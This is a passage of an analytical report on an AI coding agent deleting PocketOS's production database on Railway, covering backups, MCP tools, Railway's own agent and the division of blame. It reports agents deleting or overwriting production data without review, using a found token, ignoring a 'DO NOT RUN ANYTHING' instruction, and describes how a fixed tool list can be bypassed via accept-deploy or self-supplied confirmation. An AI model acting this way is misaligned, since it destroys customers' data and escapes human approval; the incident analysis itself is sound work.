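The log can have gaps. If the bucket is unreachable long enough for 5 GiB of log to pile up, pgBackRest discards it to keep the database running, and the customer cannot restore to moments in the gap. MySQL databases now have PITR too, with a seven-day window. Railway instead keeps their log files on the volume until the upload succeeds, so the history remains complete but the disk may fill up.

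PITR is off by default and cannot recover anything from before the customer switched it on. It is also restricted to the more expensive plans. According to a dashboard notice that a customer copied in July, backups and PITR were "only available for customers on the Pro plan". docrocket-mad, the owner of the science education business, had suggested that Railway's PostgreSQL template include an automatic export to outside storage, which would have protected customers who never open the Backups tab.

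Early users also had trouble with PITR. *Postgres PITR "No coverage yet" after >1 hour* (thibault-ml, 2026) describes a user in June who waited more than an hour for the first backup to register and then could not restore from it. Another customer replied that PITR was "generally broken" and that the snapshots of a database with over a week of backups had apparently vanished. Two complaints from the first month are weak evidence about PITR's reliability in December, but they are a good reason to practise a restore before relying on one.

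#### Does the archive survive a deletion?

The archive is in a bucket, not on the volume, so deleting the volume should leave it intact. Restoring from it might be harder, because the restore button belongs to the original database service. thibault-ml received an error message that Railway could not reach "the source service's pgBackRest catalog", with advice to check that the service was healthy. A database whose volume is gone is not healthy, so the customer might have to run pgBackRest by hand or ask Railway for help.

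Deleting the project is worse, because the bucket is part of the project. A deleted project can be restored for 48 hours. After that, the database and its archive would presumably both be gone.

An agent could also delete the archive without deleting the database. When a customer disables PITR on a single database, Railway deletes the bucket that holds the archive. In the dashboard, this is a staged change that the customer can edit to keep the archive. The command `railway postgres pitr disable` deploys the change by default, and adding `--yes` skips the confirmation prompt. A single command can therefore apparently delete four weeks of history. Railway does not say whether the 48-hour delay applies to buckets.

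### Railway's backup advice

Railway's PostgreSQL guide is more cautious than its announcements. It warns that only off-site exports survive the deletion of a project or volume. Taken literally, this contradicts the 48-hour delay, during which the volume also survives. The warning also omits the PITR bucket, which survives when only the volume is deleted.

The two are consistent if the guide describes the situation after 48 hours. But the guide doesn't mention that window, so a customer who deletes a volume and consults it could conclude that the data is lost while the restoration link is in their inbox.

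A script in the same guide undermines the warning. Railway recommends a daily export that "survives anything happening to the project", but tells the customer to create the bucket for it "in your project". Deleting the project would put the bucket at risk too. The guide also offers, in brackets, storage outside Railway, which is the option that would have protected a copy of PocketOS's data from deletion with an account token.

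### The routes Railway recommends for agents

Abdelwahab argued that agents should use tools Railway has designed for them rather than "a raw API endpoint accessed via a token sitting in a config file". Many customers evidently want such tools. De Arkland writes in *State of Railway* that tens of thousands of users a week manage Railway entirely through agents.

The main route is the remote MCP server. Abdelwahab said the customer signs in through the browser, chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access, and never stores a token on disk. The agent gets short-lived credentials and a fixed list of tools, he said, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

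The sign-in has since become less strict by default. From 4 September, according to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), the command `railway mcp` connects an agent to the remote server using the customer's existing login for the command-line tool. This keeps long-lived tokens out of the editor's settings, an improvement on PocketOS's setup, where the agent found one in a file. But the customer no longer picks projects on a consent screen, so the agent can presumably reach everything the customer can. Customers can still sign in through the browser by adding `--oauth`.

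#### What the tool list permits

The server launched in April with seven tools. De Arkland explained in *Better Rails for Agents* that Railway had deliberately kept the list short, because models choose less reliably from a long one, and hoped to shorten it further. By December, Railway listed 61 tools.

None of them deletes a volume directly, so an agent restricted to this server could not have sent the command that removed PocketOS's database. Several could still do serious damage:

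- `delete-service-backup` deletes a backup.
- `disable-database-feature` can switch off PITR, which on a single database also deletes the archive.
- `accept-deploy` puts staged changes into effect, and those can include the removal of a volume.
- `railway-agent` passes a request in ordinary English to Railway's own agent, which Railway described in June as having "access to the same primitives you do".

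The last of these was already among the original seven. It makes the fixed list much less restrictive than it seems, because an agent without a tool for deleting volumes can ask Railway's agent to stage the deletion and then call `accept-deploy`.

Railway marks destructive tools, including `accept-deploy`, so that the customer's editor can ask for approval before running them. Railway says that "clients that respect these hints will prompt for confirmation", but an editor that ignores the marks, or whose user has turned approvals off, may run the tool immediately. This resembles the arrangement that failed in April, when Railway's server relied on the software calling it to check with a person.

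A local version of the server, which runs on the customer's computer, does have a `remove_volume` tool. It shows a preview of the deletion and waits for a second call containing `confirm: true`. The preview gives the agent a chance to notice that it has picked a production volume, but the agent can supply the confirmation itself.

Abdelwahab's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement. Railway's documentation advises customers to review destructive actions and to keep the MCP server away from production "where possible", which would be unnecessary if agents could not misbehave when using it. The server does make some accidents less likely, and the 48-hour delay covers a deleted volume whichever tool an agent uses. But an agent that can also run commands on a developer's laptop can still do everything it could before the server was installed. PocketOS's agent could have had access to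 the server and still used the token it found.

### Customers' experience of Railway's own agent

The Railway Agent is supposed to stage destructive operations for review. Since April, it has also worked from the command line. Railway says that in an interactive session there, the tool asks the user to allow or deny an action that needs approval.

On 26 May, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's agent had responded to a crashed database by erasing its volume and creating an empty one. The customer's screenshots showed both changes marked "Discarded". Railway's bot concluded that neither had taken effect and that the data should still be on the original volume. The agent had proposed a dangerous repair, but the review step stopped it. The agent had also advised the customer to fetch a backup, as though the data were gone.

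Around March, before the PocketOS deletion, the customer johanstivenrengifo asked Railway's integrated AI agent to look into a connection error. According to the customer's thread, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups, and set up an empty replacement. Railway did not respond in the thread, and the customer marked it as solved without saying whether the data had been recovered. The customer may have approved a staged change without realising what it contained, or the agent may have skipped the review.

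murphycrews (2026), in *Incident Report: Railway Agent Unauthorized Infrastructure Mutation*, makes the second accusation directly. In June, according to this report, the agent wrongly decided that a service had no storage bucket. It created one, replaced the service's working credentials with those of the new bucket, and deployed the result "with no user review step". Railway had marked the report as under review but not answered it. If it is accurate, the agent either did not stage the change or applied it without asking, and the customer could not recover the old credentials from the agent, which had no access to earlier versions of the settings.

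Changing a setting can destroy data, though perhaps Railway doesn't count it as destructive. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) describes a case from July in which a user asked the agent to add LiteLLM, a program that relays requests to language models. The agent created a new database for LiteLLM but gave it the address of the production database, and LiteLLM overwrote the production data. The 48-hour delay didn't apply because no volume was deleted. To catch the mistake when reviewing the staged changes, a user would have had to spot a wrong address among the variables.

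Railway refused to restore the data. It told denseflux that its policy on user-initiated actions "includes actions taken by the Agent on your behalf". It also twice told the customer to use volume backups, which their plan did not include, and apologised after seeing a screenshot of the dashboard. So a customer bears the loss even when the mistake comes from an agent that Railway built, runs and recommends as a safer route. That is difficult to defend, particularly when the customer cannot buy backups without changing plans.

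### Guardrails

Cooper mentioned Guardrails as work in progress three days after the deletion, but the product had already appeared in Railway's changelog on 3 April. It lets a workspace's admins set rules that Railway's servers enforce in the dashboard and the API. Railway's *Guardrails* lists three policies as of November 2026:

- Members who are not admins cannot generate public Railway web addresses for services.
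- Members who are not admins cannot open public TCP proxies, which expose a service such as a database directly to the internet.
- Nobody, including admins, can deploy code from outside an approved list of GitHub organisations.

None of them concerns deletion, so Guardrails would not have stopped PocketOS's agent. They are also available only to customers who commit to a minimum spend.

The deployment rule Railway added in May has the properties that a useful rule on deletion would need. It applies to admins as well as members, covers API requests, and blocks a deployment when Railway cannot verify where the code came from. A similar policy for production volumes would have stopped a request made with Crane's token, as long as the token could not switch the policy off. De Arkland promised more policies but did not say whether any would cover deletion.

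### Crane's five demands

Crane's post made five demands of companies that let AI agents operate on production systems. The following shows how far Railway had met each one as of early December 2026.

| Demand | Status | What Railway offers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that an agent cannot complete | Not met | The API accepts a deletion without confirmation, but an admin can cancel it for 48 hours |
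| Tokens with narrower scopes | Not met | The same four credentials as in April, with no way to exclude deletion from an Admin's account token |
| Backups separate from the original data | Partly met | PITR keeps its archive in a separate bucket, but it is optional, limited by plan and in the same project; wiping a volume still deletes its backups |
| Published recovery commitments | Not met | Published windows for undoing a deletion and for PITR, but no promised recovery time and no terms for disaster backups |
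| Enforcement outside the agent's prompt | Partly met | Railway's servers enforce the 48-hour delay, but no Guardrails policy blocks deletion, and approval of MCP tools depends on the customer's editor |

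## How the blame was divided

Crane addressed all five of his demands to vendors, but many programmers thought PocketOS was most at fault. Railway accepted part of his criticism but otherwise blamed his agent and its token.

### Crane's case against the vendors

Crane accused Cursor of advertising protection that did not work. In his post, he quoted documentation describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop shell commands from damaging a production environment, and a Cursor blog that recommends human approval for privileged operations. He had paid for the most expensive model and written safety rules for the project, which is roughly what vendors advise. He also listed earlier accidents, including one in December 2025 in which Cursor's agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and went on running commands. A Cursor employee admitted to "a critical bug" in Plan Mode,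 which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan.

Crane considered Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's, because they're architectural". Every customer with production data on Railway depended on the same API, tokens and backups, and he believed most did not know how these worked. PocketOS was not the only customer affected, as antjanlaban had reported a loss eleven days earlier.

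Crane went too far in calling the deletion "not only possible but inevitable", since PocketOS could have prevented it. In his post, he admits no mistake by his company and says only that it would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. When a critic objected that he was blaming everyone except PocketOS, he conceded, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*.

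In the same reply he compared PocketOS to a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison is better than his critics allowed, because a driver who causes a crash is still entitled to the airbag, and Railway had told customers that deleted volumes would not be erased immediately. It fits the backups less well, because Railway had said in writing that they would be lost with the volume.

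Crane added that PocketOS had "owned it with our customers all weekend". But a Hacker News commenter quoted a notice from PocketOS's website that blamed the outage on "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers". The commenter called this wrong. The notice was at least misleading, because Railway's API had carried out a command from PocketOS's own agent. Crane may have been franker when he spoke to customers directly.

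His tone changed once he had his data back. He wrote in announcing the recovery that he had always loved Railway's "service stack and tooling" and wanted to help improve it, Tom's Hardware reported. Two days later he told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. He said he had thought PocketOS was protected, and gave a broader explanation than in his post, that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop."

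### Railway's answer

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted a fully permission API token" and had called an endpoint that did not delay deletion. "Granted" is misleading, because Railway itself told customers two days later that the agent had found the token on a developer's machine. Leaving a token in a forgotten file is careless, but it is different from deciding to give an agent full access.

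Railway still has a good defense. The request carried valid credentials, and Railway could not see what task the agent was working on or where PocketOS kept its keys. Railway also recovered the data, which it had refused to do for other customers, and changed the API within four days.

Abdelwahab conceded more than Cooper. He wrote that people know production and staging mean different things "even when the API treats them the same". This is close to Crane's complaint that the API did not distinguish between environments. He also said that many customers now reach Railway through an agent and have less experience than the engineers it was built for, so "the assumptions the API was built on are getting stretched". In effect, he accepted that toolmakers must allow for more mistakes than they used to. Railway had encouraged this change by promoting its platform for use with agents for months,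 which weakens any defence that the API was meant for careful programmers.

Cooper said the improvements he was discussing with Crane had all been in development before the deletion. That suggests Railway took the risks seriously, but also that it already knew about at least some of the weaknesses.

### The case against PocketOS

Brendan Eich, who created the programming language JavaScript, objected to blaming AI and wrote that the incident showed "multiple human errors". Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, called Crane's post a scathing indictment of AI and also "100% this guy's fault". Baba Aissa's (2026) report for the French site Numerama has a very similar headline, *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), which adds that internet users had ruled against Crane.

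Most of these critics faulted PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and for having no recent copy of its data outside Railway. In the thread started by sungkhum, one Railway customer thought others would be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Another customer there had added a separate backup in response to Crane's post.

The Daily WTF, a site that analyzes software failures, makes the most careful version of this argument. It compares the API to a table saw, which can take off a finger but is safe when used correctly, and says customers are responsible for learning how to use such tools. It accuses PocketOS of managing its keys badly, not reading the documentation on its backups, and relying on one company for both its database and backups. It infers from the three-month-old copy that PocketOS had once made backups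 outside Railway's volume system and then stopped, though a one-off export would also explain the copy.

Some of The Daily WTF's account goes beyond the evidence. It assumes that the token was in source control (the shared history of a project's code), while Crane said only that it was in a file on a computer. It says that Cursor requires approval for actions through outside MCP servers unless the user puts them on an allowlist, and that PocketOS had turned such protections off. But the agent deleted the volume with a shell command, so the rule for MCP servers did not apply. Crane has not said how he had set approvals, though it is a reasonable guess that he had relaxed them, because nobody stopped the command.

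Other critics wrote as if PocketOS had deliberately given the agent access to its live systems. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, traces the failure to the agent being "allowed to operate with production-level access". The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that supports journalists, writes that the developer gave the model access to production. Crane says the agent was working in staging and found the token itself, though leaving an unprotected token where an agent can read it has much the same effect as granting access.

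The complaint about unread documentation is fair for the backups but weaker for the API, because Railway's announcement contradicted the warning in its guide.

### How the press treated Railway

Crane applied the phrase "systemic failures" to "two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway. Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, repeated the phrase and attributed it to him. The Daily WTF itself called the incident "a systemic failure", but meant that everyone involved, including PocketOS, shared the fault.

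TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* judges Railway more harshly than the others do, though it doesn't use the phrase. It concludes that an agent can easily destroy data when the underlying platform "lacks basic safety features", and that AI tools are only as safe as the infrastructure they connect to. It also repeats Crane's claims about backups and tokens as fact, including the inaccurate claim that Railway's command-line tokens have blanket permissions across environments. It doesn't mention his admission about the key or the criticism of PocketOS.

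Tom's Hardware reported that Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. In its own voice, it wrote that Railway's API had "hugely amplified" the agent's misdeeds by wiping the backups. It added that Railway "appears to admit some culpability", which is a fair reading of Abdelwahab's post.

The German technology site heise online called the agent the culprit but said that missing security measures at Railway had "apparently made the fiasco truly possible". Its article, *AI agent deletes data*, drew on Crane's post and appeared before the recovery.

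These three sites formed their own judgements of Railway, but they relied mainly on Crane's description of how it worked, so their agreement adds little to his evidence. The Daily WTF's writer did go through Railway's process for creating a project token, and doubted Crane's claim that the backups were literally inside the volume.

### Changing one factor at a time

One way to test these claims is to ask what would have happened if only one thing had been different. The table applies this test to the deletion, the two days of disruption (often reported as a 30-hour outage), and the apparent loss of three months of data.

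| Change | Would the deletion still have happened? | The long disruption? | The apparent data loss? | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token that could not delete volumes | No | No | No | Railway decided which tokens to offer; PocketOS chose and stored one |
| A 48-hour delay in the API | The API would have scheduled it, and Crane could have cancelled | Probably not | Probably not | Railway |
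| Separate volume backups that Crane could restore | Yes | Probably a few hours at most | Only records newer than the last backup | Railway for storage; PocketOS for the schedule |
| A prompt reply from support | Yes | Much shorter, if Railway agreed to a restore | For a few hours, on the same condition | Railway |
| PocketOS's own nightly export, kept elsewhere | Yes | Probably a few hours | Less than a day of records | PocketOS |
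| An agent that stopped and asked | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS |

Most of these changes would probably have prevented the long disruption on their own, and no company controlled all of them. As statements about causes, "entirely the author's fault" and "inevitable" are therefore both wrong. Blame also depends on what each company had promised and what it could have foreseen, which this test does not measure.

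#### The token

A narrower token would have helped only if it prevented volume deletion, which a workspace token did not. The Daily WTF concluded that a project token for production could also delete production volumes, but does not report testing this.

PocketOS could also have kept the token off the computer. That would have stopped this command, unless the agent had found another credential, such as a logged-in session of Railway's command-line tool. Critics are therefore right that PocketOS could have prevented the deletion without Railway's help. But Crane needed some credential to manage his domains, and Railway didn't offer one limited to that job.

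#### The delay

The delay before deletion required no preparation by PocketOS, and Railway added it to the API within four days, so it was evidently not very difficult to build. These facts are the best support for Crane's view that Railway's design mattered more than the agent's behaviour, although the delay would have helped only if Crane had noticed the deletion in time.

#### Backups and support

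Storing backups separately would not have been enough alone. Railway says it already kept disaster backups off site, but Crane could not restore one himself, so they did not help the rental firms on Saturday morning. A separate volume backup that he could see and restore would have let him start restoring data on Friday afternoon. How much he recovered would have depended on his backup schedule.

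A prompt reply from Railway could have had almost the same effect. If Railway had begun the restore on Friday evening, the firms would probably have had their bookings back before opening on Saturday. But support usually refused such requests, and a quick refusal would still have left Crane with his three-month-old copy.

#### PocketOS's own export

If PocketOS had exported its database at 3 a.m. every day to storage that the token gave no access to, and the agent had deleted the volume at 3 p.m. on Friday, PocketOS would have lost twelve hours of records instead of three months. Crane would still have had to set up a new database, load the export and rebuild Friday's bookings from Stripe and email, but this probably wouldn't have taken the weekend.

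Keeping backups elsewhere also protects against failures that have nothing to do with agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian fund that had kept backups elsewhere. It recommends that anyone with valuable data do the same, whichever cloud they use. UniSuper's backups mattered even though the mistake was Google's. A customer can be able to prevent a loss without having caused it, which is a reasonable answer to those who put all the blame on PocketOS.

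#### The agent

If the agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked for help, the deletion would almost certainly not have happened. Anthropic's training of the model, Cursor's system prompt and approval features, and PocketOS's project rules and settings all influenced whether the agent would do so.

Having the agent ask for permission just before the deletion would have been less reliable. By its later account, the agent thought it was deleting a staging volume. If it had asked, "May I delete the staging volume to fix this?", Crane might well have said yes, and the same command would have removed the production database. Seeing the volume's identifier would not have warned him. He would have had a better chance of catching the mistake if Cursor had shown him the full command and he had noticed that it used his token for managing domains.
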